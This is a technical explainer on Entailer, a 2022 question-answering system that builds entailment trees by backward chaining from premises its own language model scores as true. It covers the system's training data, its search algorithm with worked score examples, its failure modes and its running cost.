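# Question answering by backward chaining from premises the model itself judges true

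## Proofs in plain sentences before 2022: entailment trees and backward chaining

Question answering by backward chaining makes a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) support its answers with reasons. For each possible answer to a question, the model writes premises from which that answer would follow. The system discards any premise that the same model does not score as true, then tries to prove the remaining premises in the same way. It returns the answer whose chain of reasons scores best. The defining system is Entailer, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, *Entailer*, 2022).

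The method is attractive because a reader who doubts an answer can check the chain for a false premise or a step that does not follow. Most of what the method needs existed by 2022, but no earlier system had combined it in this way.

### Hypotheses, premises and trees

Suppose a question asks which of four objects conducts electricity, and one option is a nail. Combining the question with each option gives four declarative sentences, called hypotheses, one of which is "A nail conducts electricity". A premise is a sentence offered, usually together with another, as a reason for a hypothesis. Here the premises are "A nail is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity". Together they entail the hypothesis, because a reasonable reader who accepted both would also accept it.

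A premise can itself be the conclusion of a smaller step. For example, "A nail is made of metal" follows from "A nail is made of iron" and "Iron is a metal." Joining the steps gives an entailment tree, with the hypothesis at the root and the sentences that have nothing beneath them at the leaves. A tree is a valid chain of reasoning if every leaf is true and every step holds, and these are separate conditions. "A nail is made of wood" and "Wood conducts electricity" together entail the hypothesis that a nail conducts electricity, but both are false. "A nail is made of metal" and "Nails are sharp" are both true but don't entail it.

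Entailment in this sense is looser than formal deduction. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) require only a conclusion that "a person would typically infer", a standard they took from earlier work on textual entailment. One of their example steps takes the premises that an animal's shell is usually hard and that something hard can be used for protection, and concludes that the shell is usually hard *for* protection. A logician would object that being useful for a purpose is different from existing for it, but most readers would accept the step, and in this literature that is enough to call the result a proof.

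### EntailmentBank

Dalvi and colleagues wrote that guideline for EntailmentBank, the first dataset of multistep entailment trees. It covers 1,840 questions from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions. Three trained annotators, all graduate or undergraduate students, built the trees. They started from a question, its correct answer and a pool of possibly relevant sentences from WorldTree, a corpus of science and general knowledge. They dragged sentences into place, wrote the intermediate conclusions, and added their own facts where the pool lacked a necessary one. A different annotator then reviewed the steps. Each tree took about 20 minutes on average, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps, but half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

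The dataset also gave a first measure of how well a model could write such trees. Dalvi and colleagues trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on increasingly hard versions of the task. When the model received the hypothesis and exactly the right leaf sentences, 35.3% of its trees matched the annotators' tree in every respect. This fell to 25.6% when the input also included irrelevant sentences, and to 2.9% when the system had to find the sentences in the whole corpus.

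These figures understate how many of the trees were good, since one set of premises often allows several good trees and the scoring accepted little variation. Human judges accepted 58% of a sample of 50 trees from the easiest condition. But strict scoring probably does not explain the sharp drop in the last condition. The search component found only 66.1% of the needed sentences on average, and a tree with a missing leaf cannot match the reference tree.

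### Searching from either end

A program can search for a proof from facts and rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the facts and adds whatever follows from them until it reaches the wanted conclusion. Backward chaining starts from the conclusion, looks for premises that would establish it, and then looks for premises that would establish those. Expert systems written in the style of Prolog, a programming language built around logical rules, work backward. In an example from *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022), a program tries to prove that flu is contagious. It finds a rule that a disease is contagious if it is another name for a contagious disease, and then tries to prove each condition of the rule. Such programs could show exactly how they reached a conclusion, but people had to write the rules by hand, which made the systems expensive and brittle.

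*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) replaced the formal rules with English ones. In its example, the supplied text includes the facts that Charlie is blue and big, and the rules that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. The question is whether Charlie is quiet. One version of ProofWriter answers by forward chaining. The model writes one new conclusion (Charlie is kind), adds it to the text, writes another (Charlie is young), and continues until nothing more follows. The program then looks for "Charlie is quiet" among the results. A backward search would start with "quiet", which requires "big" and "young". "Big" is given, so the search would only need to trace "young" back through "kind" to "blue".

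Forward and backward chaining arrive at the same proof, but forward chaining also writes out everything that follows about the other people in the text. This adds little work when the list of facts is short. If the starting point is everything a language model could assert about the world, forward chaining has no obvious place to begin and no clear point at which to stop, whereas backward chaining can still work from the hypothesis.

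### Provers that needed their facts supplied

ProofWriter belongs to a line of work in which the facts always came with the question. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained language models on synthetic collections of English facts and rules, and reached 99% accuracy in judging whether a further statement followed. *PRover* (2020) added a proof to each answer. On questions that needed five steps of reasoning, Tafjord and colleagues found that 99.3% of PRover's answers were correct but only 65.1% of its proofs, so at least a third of the questions got a right answer with a wrong proof. ProofWriter got 86.4% of the proofs right on the same questions. Tafjord and colleagues also complained that nothing in PRover guaranteed that the model "believed" its proofs, and Entailer later raises the same concern.

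*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tied the answer more closely to the reasoning. Each step has a selection stage, which picks sentences from the supplied passage, and an inference stage, which writes down what follows from them. The inference stage is given only the selected sentences, without the question or the rest of the passage. The last inference is the answer. When the selection stage could write freely, it often made up facts, so the researchers had the model score each sentence in the passage and took the one with the highest score. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) also restricts selection to the supplied sentences, for the same reason.

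That restriction works only if the passage contains everything the proof needs, which Creswell and colleagues state as an assumption. Tafjord and colleagues surveyed stepwise provers and found that all of them needed to be given their facts. Most of these provers chained forward, but one, Braid, chained backward like Entailer. The survey names LeapOfThought, a 2020 system, as a partial exception because it combined given facts with knowledge stored in the model. However, it could make only single-step inferences and did not write out the stored knowledge it used.

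### Explanations with no facts supplied

Chain-of-thought prompting has no such requirement. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few examples with written-out reasoning before a question, and large models then wrote their own reasoning before answering. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The written reasoning is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than that of water, so it would float.

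The method never asks the model separately whether that density is correct, and nothing forces the final answer to agree with the sentences before it. The reasoning does seem to matter on average. When Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer, accuracy on maths problems was about the same as with no reasoning. But we can't tell from an average whether a particular answer came from the chain printed above it.

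Researchers disagree somewhat about how often chains of thought go wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to correct answers on maths word problems and found 48 of them sound. The other two reached the right number by coincidence. Creswell and colleagues cite the same paper's supplementary material but describe the chains as "often wrong even when the final answer is correct". Two in 50 hardly supports "often", at least for arithmetic. A better-supported criticism is that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't guarantee a sound chain, and Wei and colleagues themselves leave open what computation supports an answer.

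### A working definition of belief

Entailer's test of whether a model would affirm a premise comes from *BeliefBank*, by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021). They asked a language model yes/no questions and stored each answer as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence, as in ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9).

Kassner and colleagues expected a system that believes a sentence to answer paraphrases of it in the same way, and to answer correctly about what it implies. Language models often fail to do this. Theirs answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but "no" when the question included a reminder that swallows are not fish. To measure the problem, they took rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and counted how often the model accepted the first half but rejected the second. Much of their paper describes a memory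 and a constraint solver that repair such inconsistencies.

Tafjord and colleagues kept a minimal definition of belief for Entailer, under which a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They acknowledge that stricter definitions exist and prefer the word "belief" to "knowledge" because the statement may be false. By this definition, the model in the example believed that swallows have gills, regardless of what it would have answered about fish. This report later discusses how much "faithful" and "truthful" can mean under this definition.

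### The two test sets

Entailer's accuracy figures come from two collections of multiple-choice questions. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, OpenBookQA (OBQA). It has 5,957 questions with four options each, and an "open book" of 1,326 elementary science facts on which crowdworkers based the questions. One question asks which of these would let the most heat travel through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. The book includes the fact that metal is a thermal conductor, but the reader has to know that steel is a metal. The reasoning therefore has the same structure as the proof about the nail.

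Mihaylov and colleagues kept only questions that two simple solvers both got wrong, one based on text search and the other on word association. They estimated human accuracy at close to 92%. In a sample of 100 questions, they found 21 that a person could answer without the associated science fact.

*QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 3,864 two-option questions about how one quantity changes with another. For example, if Mona's city begins to produce more pollutants, does its air quality increase or decrease? The dataset includes 400 background sentences, and the one for this question states that more pollutants mean poorer air quality. Half of the questions are "flipped" versions, which crowdworkers reworded so that the other option became correct. They are useful for detecting systems that merely match "more" with "more". People scored 95.0%, and guessing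 would give 50%. A model trained on general science questions scored 76.0% on the original versions but 33.2% on the flipped ones.

The two datasets test chaining to different degrees. The Entailer paper describes both as typically requiring several steps of reasoning, but the QuaRTz paper, which shares two authors with it, says that QuaRTz questions do not require chaining. They ask a reader to apply one general sentence to a particular case, so a deep tree is less useful for answering them.

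Entailer answered both question sets zero-shot, after being trained once on other data and frozen. The tests used OBQA's 500 test questions and 557 questions from QuaRTz. The QuaRTz questions came from that dataset's training portion, but this makes no material difference because Entailer never trained on them. However, the model may well have seen some of the science facts behind the OBQA questions. OBQA's open book is a selection from WorldTree, and so are most of the leaf sentences in EntailmentBank, which supplied much of Entailer's training data.

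### When nobody supplies the facts

Neither test gives Entailer a list of facts to reason from. The provers described above could not work without such a list, and chain-of-thought prompting could, but it did not check what the model wrote. In 2021, Dalvi and colleagues had already trained a version of their tree-writing model that received only a question and its answer and had to write every sentence in the tree itself, including the leaves. On a sample from a separate set of test questions covering several domains, they judged about 35% of its trees to be valid and substantive. About a quarter of the rest were valid but largely repeated the question and answer.

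They warned that such a model can produce false or nonsensical statements, and suggested checking each one with a fact-verification system and generating a new explanation if any failed. Standard fact-verification systems compare a claim with documents, so this check would again require an outside source. Entailer instead uses the model that wrote a premise to check it.

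## Entailer, 2022: generating one reasoning step and checking it

In Entailer, the same network writes premises and checks them. Tafjord and colleagues started from T5, the 11-billion-parameter model that Dalvi and colleagues had trained to write whole entailment trees, and trained it on three smaller tasks:

- Given a hypothesis, write a set of premises that may entail it.
- Given a single statement, score from 0 to 1 whether it is true. This is the direct score, s_d.
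- Given premises and a conclusion, score from 0 to 1 whether the premises entail the conclusion. This is the entailment score, s_e.

### One model, three tasks

The paper illustrates all three tasks with an example about a paperclip. For the hypothesis "A paperclip is made of metal", the model writes the premises "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". It gives the first premise a direct score of 0.995 and the step from the two premises to the hypothesis an entailment score of 0.998.

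T5 can only output text, so in both scoring tasks it outputs "true" or "false", and the score is the probability it gives to "true". Tafjord and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a yes, so by their definition the model believes a statement if the statement's direct score is above that threshold. The entailment score should not depend on whether the premises are true, since false premises can still entail a conclusion, as in the earlier example of the wooden nail.

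A short label in the input determines which task the model performs. This set-up comes from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system also from the Allen Institute for AI. Tafjord and Clark (2021), in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*, trained one T5 model to produce whichever part of a question-and-answer record the input specified. Macaw could answer a question, but it could also start from the answer "elephant" alone and produce the question "Which animal has the largest ears?" Training one model on several tasks reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. Across seven datasets, the multi-task model on which Tafjord and Clark built Macaw scored at most 1.6 points lower than a version trained only to answer questions, and on two datasets it scored slightly higher. Entailer's public release, *entailer-11b*, takes its input in Macaw's format.

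This is a self-check because the same model writes the premises and judges them. A separate fact-checking model might be more accurate, but its scores wouldn't show whether the model that wrote the premises would affirm them. The method doesn't need a specially trained model. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) point out in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* that a large general model such as GPT-3 could write the premises when asked for a two-step explanation. Further prompts could then check each premise and the step itself.

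### Choosing one step from several

To find premises for a hypothesis, Entailer goes through four stages:

1. The model writes k sets of premises, usually with two premises in each set.
2. The model gives every premise a direct score and every set an entailment score.
3. The program discards a set if any of its scores is below 0.5.
4. The program multiplies the scores within each remaining set and keeps the set with the highest product.

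For a set with two premises, p₁ and p₂, the product is s_d(p₁) × s_d(p₂) × s_e. The table below applies the procedure to four possible sets for the paperclip hypothesis. The 0.995 and 0.998 in the first row come from the paper, and the other scores are hypothetical.

| Premises | Direct scores | Entailment score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip is made of steel. Steel is a metal. | 0.995, 0.99 | 0.998 | Product 0.983 |
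| A paperclip is shiny. Shiny things are made of metal. | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.95 | Product 0.513 |
| A paperclip is made of oak. Oak is a metal. | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | Discarded |
| A paperclip holds paper together. Steel is a metal. | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.04 | Discarded |

The program would keep the first set because the second, which also passes every check, has a lower product. Middling scores such as the second set's 0.60 are probably uncommon in practice. When Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues reused Entailer's model in a later system (*Language Models with Rationality*, 2023), they rescaled its raw scores because these tended towards 0 or 1.

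The product does not include the hypothesis's direct score, so a step can support a hypothesis that the model would otherwise doubt. In an example from Tafjord and colleagues, Entailer was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that it is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

Entailer generates varied premises with nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, would produce the same premises every time. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, called top-p. Entailer sets top-p to 0.95, which excludes a long tail of very unlikely words. Holtzman and colleagues blame that tail for the incoherent text that models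 produce when they sample from every possible word.

Entailer also sets the temperature to 2.0. A temperature above 1 makes sampling favour likely words less strongly. At 2.0, a word that was nine times as likely as another becomes only three times as likely. This makes the premises more varied. It probably also produces more bad ones, but the later checks can remove them.

The experiments used k = 1 and k = 6. With k = 1, the model writes one set by greedy decoding, and the program can only accept or reject it. With k = 6, the program picks the best of six sets, but only for the original hypothesis. When Entailer then looks for support for the premises themselves, it uses a single greedy set each time. This restriction saves a lot of computation. A set with two premises requires one call to the model to write it and three to score it, so six sets require 24 calls for each answer option.

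### Training data, good and bad

Tafjord and colleagues took their examples of good reasoning from EntailmentBank. They split the entailment trees for its 1,313 training questions into single steps, which gave 4,175 valid steps with about 9,000 true premises. Splitting the trees suits backward chaining because an intermediate conclusion such as "A nail is made of metal" appears as a premise in one step and as the hypothesis in another. The model therefore learns to support the kinds of sentences it will later write as premises.

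EntailmentBank contains only examples of good reasoning. These are enough to teach a model to write premises, but not enough to teach it to check them. If every training label is "true", a model can get every example right by always answering "true".

The checks also have many proofs to reject, because the model will write a proof for any hypothesis, true or false. An early version of Entailer, trained only on EntailmentBank, supported the hypothesis "A rabbit has six legs" with the premises "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs". The model's task is to write premises that entail the hypothesis, as these do, but the task doesn't require the premises to be true.

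Tafjord and colleagues used this weakness to collect the negative examples they needed. They ran the early version, without any checking, on the three wrong options for each EntailmentBank question and got 3,939 proofs of false hypotheses. Each proof should contain a mistake, because a valid step from true premises should not lead to a false conclusion. They then had to find each mistake.

The researchers dropped the few proofs with more than two premises and gave the other 3,673 to crowdworkers. Three workers judged each proof, and three more judged any case where the first three reached no majority. The researchers then removed the premises and steps that still had no majority verdict, including 282 steps (about 8%). This left 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled steps. Some disagreement is unsurprising when the standard is what a reasonable person would infer.

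Many of these labels are positive. In the rabbit proof, the first premise is true and the step is valid, and only "Animals have six legs" is false. Such examples are useful because EntailmentBank contains no valid steps with false premises.

The instructions asked crowdworkers to judge the premises separately from the reasoning. In one sample question, the early system had chosen "dog" as the animal that can fly, on the grounds that dogs are animals and animals can fly. Workers first said whether each of these premises was generally true. They then imagined that someone had convinced them of both, and said whether they would accept the conclusion. The right response is that the second premise is false but the reasoning is good. The instructions also said that all the conclusions were meant to be false, which may have led some workers to find fault with steps they would otherwise have accepted.

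The researchers also varied the form of the inputs. They collected up to four wordings of each hypothesis, including the handwritten original and versions that programs wrote from the question and answer. Half of the input formats included the question and answer alongside the hypothesis. Half included a context, which mixed sentences from the correct proof with less relevant ones. The context lets users give Entailer outside facts, but the 2022 tests did not use it.

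The researchers trained the model for 20,000 updates of eight examples each, then froze it. The roughly 16,000 premises in the training data probably changed some of the model's verdicts about science. A direct score therefore describes what the model affirms after this training, which may differ from what the original T5 would have affirmed.

### Which check should catch which error

On one OBQA question, Entailer wrongly concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together. Its premises were that a desert contains little water, and that as water decreases, plants have to grow closer together to conserve it. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false, so the check on individual premises should have given it a low direct score.

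In the other, Entailer concluded that new leaves begin to grow during the fall. Its premises were that old leaves begin to fall during that season and that new leaves begin to grow. Both are acceptable as general statements, but they don't imply that the new leaves grow in the fall, so the entailment score should have been low.

Both proofs passed the self-check, so the model must have scored every part of them at 0.5 or above. The check can remove a false premise only if the model scores it as false. If the model has learned something wrong about desert plants, it may write a false premise and then confirm it.

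Other errors can pass even when both checks work as intended. Crowdworkers were told to count a sentence as true if it was generally true, even with exceptions. By this standard, "Birds can fly" and "A penguin is a bird" are both true, and many people would agree that together they entail "A penguin can fly". The crowdworkers' form had a separate option for facts that are generally correct but don't hold in the particular situation, but Entailer has no third score for this.

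The entailment check was also trained on almost no bad arguments for true conclusions. The invalid steps in its training data all came from proofs of wrong answers, while the steps from EntailmentBank were all valid and led to true conclusions. The model could therefore have done fairly well in training by scoring a step as valid whenever the conclusion looked true.

Other models do have trouble with bad arguments for true conclusions. In *BaRDa*, Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) built a set of 3,000 steps with separate labels for truth and validity. They had noticed in earlier work that models tend to accept a step when all the statements in it are true. In one example, the premises are that armour is made of metal and that metal conducts heat, and the conclusion is that armour conducts electricity. All three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. GPT-4 rejected only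 42.1% of such steps, compared with 90.0% of invalid steps that contained at least one false statement.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a similar result when they tested ten newer models on formal syllogisms. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, correctly rejected 98.0% of invalid syllogisms with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true conclusions. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, the figures rose to 100% and 86.6%. The researchers also found that the models' internal activity pattern for "valid" closely resembled the one for "true". Adding the "true" pattern to a model's activity could change its verdict on whether an argument was valid.

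Neither study tested Entailer. Its training on separate labels for truth and validity may have reduced the problem, since examples like the rabbit proof penalise a model that confuses the two. But Entailer's entailment score comes from a single word with no written reasoning before it, and Bertolazzi and colleagues found the bias stronger under that condition.

If Entailer shares this bias, the effect on its answers may be small, because the entailment check would still reject most invalid arguments for wrong answers. The effect on its explanations would be larger. The check would accept invalid arguments for right answers more often, and a reader would then see a correct answer and true premises that don't entail it.

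## Entailer, 2022: building the full tree and choosing an answer

To build a longer chain, Entailer repeats the single-step procedure on each premise. It keeps the longer argument only if that argument scores better than the shorter one. It then chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

Entailer searches once per hypothesis, so a true/false question needs two searches. For an open-ended question, Macaw first generates several answers, and Entailer can only choose among them. A separate T5 model writes the hypotheses.

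### The recursive search

Tafjord and colleagues set out the search as Algorithm 1 in their appendix. Besides its direct score, s_d, a statement can have a proof score, s_r, which measures how well the premises beneath it support it. The program keeps one of the two as the statement's overall score, s. For a statement H, the search has five stages:

1. The model gives H a direct score. The program converts this into a direct confidence, c_d, which is the larger of s_d and 1 − s_d.
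2. The program finds the best single step for H with the filter from the previous section. The step has premises p₁ and p₂ and an entailment score, s_e.
3. If s_e is greater than c_d, the program runs this whole procedure on each premise to get its overall score. Otherwise, it sets s_r to 0 and goes no deeper.
4. The program calculates the proof score: s_r(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × s_e.
5. If s_r is greater than c_d, the program keeps the premises and everything beneath them, and H's overall score becomes s_r. Otherwise it discards them, H becomes a leaf, and its overall score stays at s_d.

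The researchers also limit the tree's depth to either one step or three. The original hypothesis is exempt from the tests in stages 3 and 5. It gets at least one step if any step survives the filter, and its overall score is always its proof score. Without this exemption, the program could pick an answer on its direct score alone and have no reasons to support it.

The test in stage 3 saves work without losing any useful proofs. No score can exceed 1, so a proof's score can't exceed the entailment score s_e of its top step. If s_e is 0.96 and the model is already 0.98 confident in H, even premises that score 1 could not produce a better score. The program can't use the premises' direct scores to rule out a step in this way, because further steps might raise them.

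The direct confidence c_d differs from the direct score s_d only when the score is below 0.5. A score of 0.03, for example, gives a confidence of 0.97 that the statement is false. The filter has already removed every premise that scores below 0.5, so c_d equals s_d for every statement in the tree except possibly the original hypothesis, which is exempt from the comparison. The rule is therefore to keep a proof if it scores higher than the statement does by itself. The difference between c_d and s_d matters only in a variant that lets direct answers compete with proofs.

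### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose the question is which object conducts electricity, and one hypothesis, "A suit of armor conducts electricity", has a direct score of 0.60. The best step has two premises, "A suit of armor is made of metal" (0.90) and "Metals conduct electricity" (0.98), and an entailment score of 0.97. A proof with only this step has a score of 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.856.

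The program then tries to support the first premise. The model writes "A suit of armor is made of steel" (0.97) and "Steel is a metal" (0.99), and gives the step an entailment score of 0.98. This is above 0.90, so the program continues. If neither new premise's score can be improved, the proof score for "A suit of armor is made of metal" is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.941. This is higher than the direct score of 0.90, so the program keeps the new step.

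The best step for "Metals conduct electricity" has an entailment score of 0.96, below the premise's direct score of 0.98, so the premise stays a leaf. The hypothesis now scores 0.941 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.895.

| Statement | Direct score | Proof score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suit of armor conducts electricity | 0.60 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| A suit of armor is made of metal | 0.90 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
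| A suit of armor is made of steel | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Steel is a metal | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Metals conduct electricity | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

The final score is the product of the three leaves' direct scores and the two steps' entailment scores. The 0.60 and the 0.90 no longer affect it because the program has replaced both with proofs.

A rival hypothesis is "A wooden chair conducts electricity", with a direct score of 0.03. Its best step uses the premises "A wooden chair contains metal screws" (0.70) and "Metals conduct electricity" (0.98). The entailment score is only 0.55, since a few screws would not make the whole chair conduct. All three scores are above 0.5, so the step passes the filter, and the proof score is 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.55 = 0.377. More steps couldn't make this hypothesis win, because its score can never exceed 0.55. If the other options also score below 0.895, Entailer answers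 "a suit of armor" and shows the tree.

A real tree from the paper has the same shape. Asked what a magnet will stick to, Entailer chose a belt buckle, because a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic and a magnet will stick to magnetic metals. It supported the first premise with two more, that metal is sometimes magnetic and that a belt buckle is made of metal. It left the premise about magnets unsupported. By the rule in stage 5, the model must have been more confident in the proof that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic than in the statement alone.

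### Choosing a step before exploring it

The algorithm, which Tafjord and colleagues describe as a search for the best tree, does not compare all the trees it could build. When the model writes six sets of premises for the original hypothesis, the program ranks them by their one-step scores and explores only the highest-scoring set.

This can make the program miss a better proof. Suppose the model had also written "A suit of armor is made of steel" (0.97) and "Steel conducts electricity" (0.92), with an entailment score of 0.98. The program would choose this set because its one-step score would be 0.875, higher than the 0.856 in the worked example. If no further step improved it, the hypothesis would finish at 0.875, even though the other set could have reached 0.895.

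*Braid*, an earlier backward-chaining system (Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci, 2020), avoided this problem by first building one large graph in which a goal could keep several alternative supports. An optimisation program then selected exactly one support for each goal it included, to maximise the product of all the confidences. Braid could therefore compare whole proofs. Doing the same in Entailer would mean exploring up to six trees per answer option instead of one.

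### Stopping at beliefs instead of facts

Backward chaining usually stops when it reaches something already established. In *LAMBADA* (2022), for example, a language model works backward through supplied facts and rules. It breaks a goal into smaller goals until the facts prove or disprove them, no more rules apply, or the search reaches a limit such as a maximum depth.

Braid could generate some of its rules, but the leaves of its proofs were still facts from its knowledge base. In one example, a children's story describes a girl called Zoey putting her plant near a sunny window, and the question is why. A neural model supplies the missing rule that contact with light makes a plant healthy. The proof also relies on facts about Zoey that a reader can find in the story.

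Entailer has no such facts to reach. As Tafjord and colleagues point out, it stops when it reaches strongly believed statements and more chaining can't improve the score. A leaf is therefore a statement for which the model could not find stronger support, and it may be false.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues give an example from TeachMe, a system that uses Entailer and lets people correct it. TeachMe was asked whether a magnet can attract a penny and told that a penny is made of copper. It answered yes, based on the false premise that a magnet can attract copper. A search through a reliable collection of facts would not have ended at that premise. The error was discovered only because the user knew that magnets don't attract copper.

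"Strongly believed" also slightly overstates the model's confidence in the leaves, since the only fixed requirement is that a leaf scores at least 0.5. The rule compares a statement's direct score with the score of the best proof available. "A wooden chair contains metal screws" scored only 0.70 in the worked example, but it would stay a leaf if the model couldn't write a better argument for it. Statements at the depth limit become leaves whether or not the model could have supported them further.

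### Premises that no proof can rescue

The program applies that requirement before it looks for any support. If a premise has a direct score of 0.45, the program discards the whole set of premises containing it, without checking whether the model could prove that premise.

As a result, the algorithm treats the same sentence differently depending on where it appears. Suppose the direct score of "A suit of armor conducts electricity" were 0.45 instead of 0.60. As an answer hypothesis, its final score would still be 0.895, because a hypothesis's direct score does not count. But if a question about lightning needed the sentence as a premise, the program would discard it without searching for a proof, even though the model has all the beliefs needed for a good one.

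A low score does the most damage below the original hypothesis, where the model writes only one set of premises for each statement, because it ends the attempt to support that statement. For the original hypothesis, five other sets may still be available.

A benefit of the discard rule is that the model affirms every statement in the finished tree when asked about it separately, except possibly the hypothesis. If the program kept doubtful premises because it had proofs of them, the middle of a tree could contain statements that the model would deny.

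REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues built on Entailer's model in 2023, instead keeps statements that the model labels false and continues to look for reasons to accept them. A constraint solver then looks for the set of true/false labels that conflicts least with the model's confidence in each statement and each step. In one example, the model initially rejected the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that the first statement follows from these two. The solver changed that statement's label to true, which gave the right answer.

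Entailer could also have recovered from this mistake, since the rejected statement was one of the answer options. REFLEX can make the same kind of correction anywhere in its graph, but its final judgment of a statement may differ from the model's direct answer about it.

### What a score of zero means

The direct score and the proof score both run from 0 to 1. A direct score near 0 means that the model judges the statement false, while a proof score of 0 means that the program has no proof, as Tafjord and colleagues note. In the worked example, "Metals conduct electricity" has a proof score of 0 even though the model is 98% confident that it is true.

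A zero can arise because the step failed the filter, or because the program did not pursue a step that looked sound but could not have beaten the direct score. Neither is a reason to doubt the statement.

Entailer can conclude that a statement is false only by proving something incompatible with it. For a yes/no question such as the one about the penny, it tries to prove both the statement and its negation, then reports the better proof. For a multiple-choice question, a wrong option loses because another option has a stronger proof, and no step in the algorithm tries to disprove the wrong option directly.

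Algorithm 1 doesn't specify what to do if every option scores 0. This apparently never happened in the 2022 tests, since Tafjord and colleagues' counts of proof depth cover every test question. In that case, TeachMe shows the user the facts it considered during the search and prompts them for guidance.

### Deeper searches can only raise a score

The program keeps a new step only if it raises the score of the statement above it. A higher score for a premise raises the product that contains it, and so on up to the hypothesis. For a given first step, a deeper search can therefore raise the hypothesis's score but never lower it.

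A deeper search can also raise the score of a false hypothesis. For example, suppose the right answer has a proof score of 0.80 and none of its premises' scores can be improved. A wrong answer has premises that score 0.85 and 0.95 and an entailment score of 0.97, which multiply to 0.783. With one-step proofs, Entailer chooses the right answer. If a deeper search raises the 0.85 to 0.93, the wrong answer's score rises to 0.857 and Entailer chooses it instead.

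A deeper search improves accuracy only if it raises the scores of right answers more than those of wrong ones. It might do so, because true statements probably have more good arguments for them. But the rule also biases scores upward. If the model overrates a bad argument for a premise, the inflated score replaces the direct one, whereas if it underrates a good argument, the program discards the argument and keeps the direct score. Tafjord and colleagues found no significant effect of depth on accuracy, which a later section covers in more detail.

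Entailer also never searches for evidence against a premise. If the model gives "Copper is magnetic" a high direct score, a search for support can only confirm it. REFLEX pairs each statement with its negation, searches for reasons for each, and penalises any result that accepts both, so strong support for "Copper is not magnetic" could count against the original statement.

### When breaking a statement down helps

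The suit of armor example shows the method at its best, because the model is confident in the premises but unsure of the conclusion. Its training text probably contained few sentences about whether armor conducts electricity. Sentences about what armor is made of and what metals do are much more common.

By contrast, a proof doesn't make it easier to look up a single fact. Tafjord and colleagues use the example "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", which the model already scores very highly. This hypothesis follows from the premises that the largest planet has the greatest mass and that Jupiter has the greatest mass in the solar system, but the model has to recall the second premise just as it would the original statement.

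A high direct score is hard to beat. If all three scores in a two-premise step are equal, each must be above 0.843 to beat a direct score of 0.60, and above 0.993 to beat one of 0.98. The program will therefore tend to extend the tree only beneath statements the model is uncertain about.

This matches the amount of reasoning to the complexity of the problem, as Tafjord and colleagues say, but only below the original hypothesis. For the hypothesis itself, the algorithm always requires a reasoning step, even if that step lowers the score. If Jupiter's direct score were 0.99 and its proof score 0.93, the program would use 0.93. This usually does no harm, since the other planets should have much weaker proofs. But if all the premises the model writes for Jupiter fail the filter, the right answer gets 0 and loses to any planet with a surviving proof.

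The depth of the finished trees also casts some doubt on the idea that the program matches its reasoning to the problem. With a limit of three steps, the winning proofs had these depths:

| Depth of winning proof | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 (32%) | 123 (22%) |
| 2 | 232 (46%) | 256 (46%) |
| 3 | 106 (21%) | 178 (32%) |

QuaRTz questions had deeper trees than OBQA questions, even though they need little chaining. The program checks whether an extra step raises the score, not whether the question needs one. Perhaps the model is less sure of statements about particular situations, such as the air in Mona's city, which leaves more room for a proof to raise its confidence.

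### Running cost

The search is slow. On one GPU with 48 GB of memory, a four-option question took about 80 seconds on average with one-step proofs and about 360 seconds with proofs of up to three steps. At those speeds, the 500 OBQA test questions would take about 11 hours with one-step proofs and 50 hours with the longer ones. Direct answering with the same model takes only four scoring calls per question. Both methods need a GPU with a lot of memory, because the model file that the Allen Institute for AI released is 45.2 GB.

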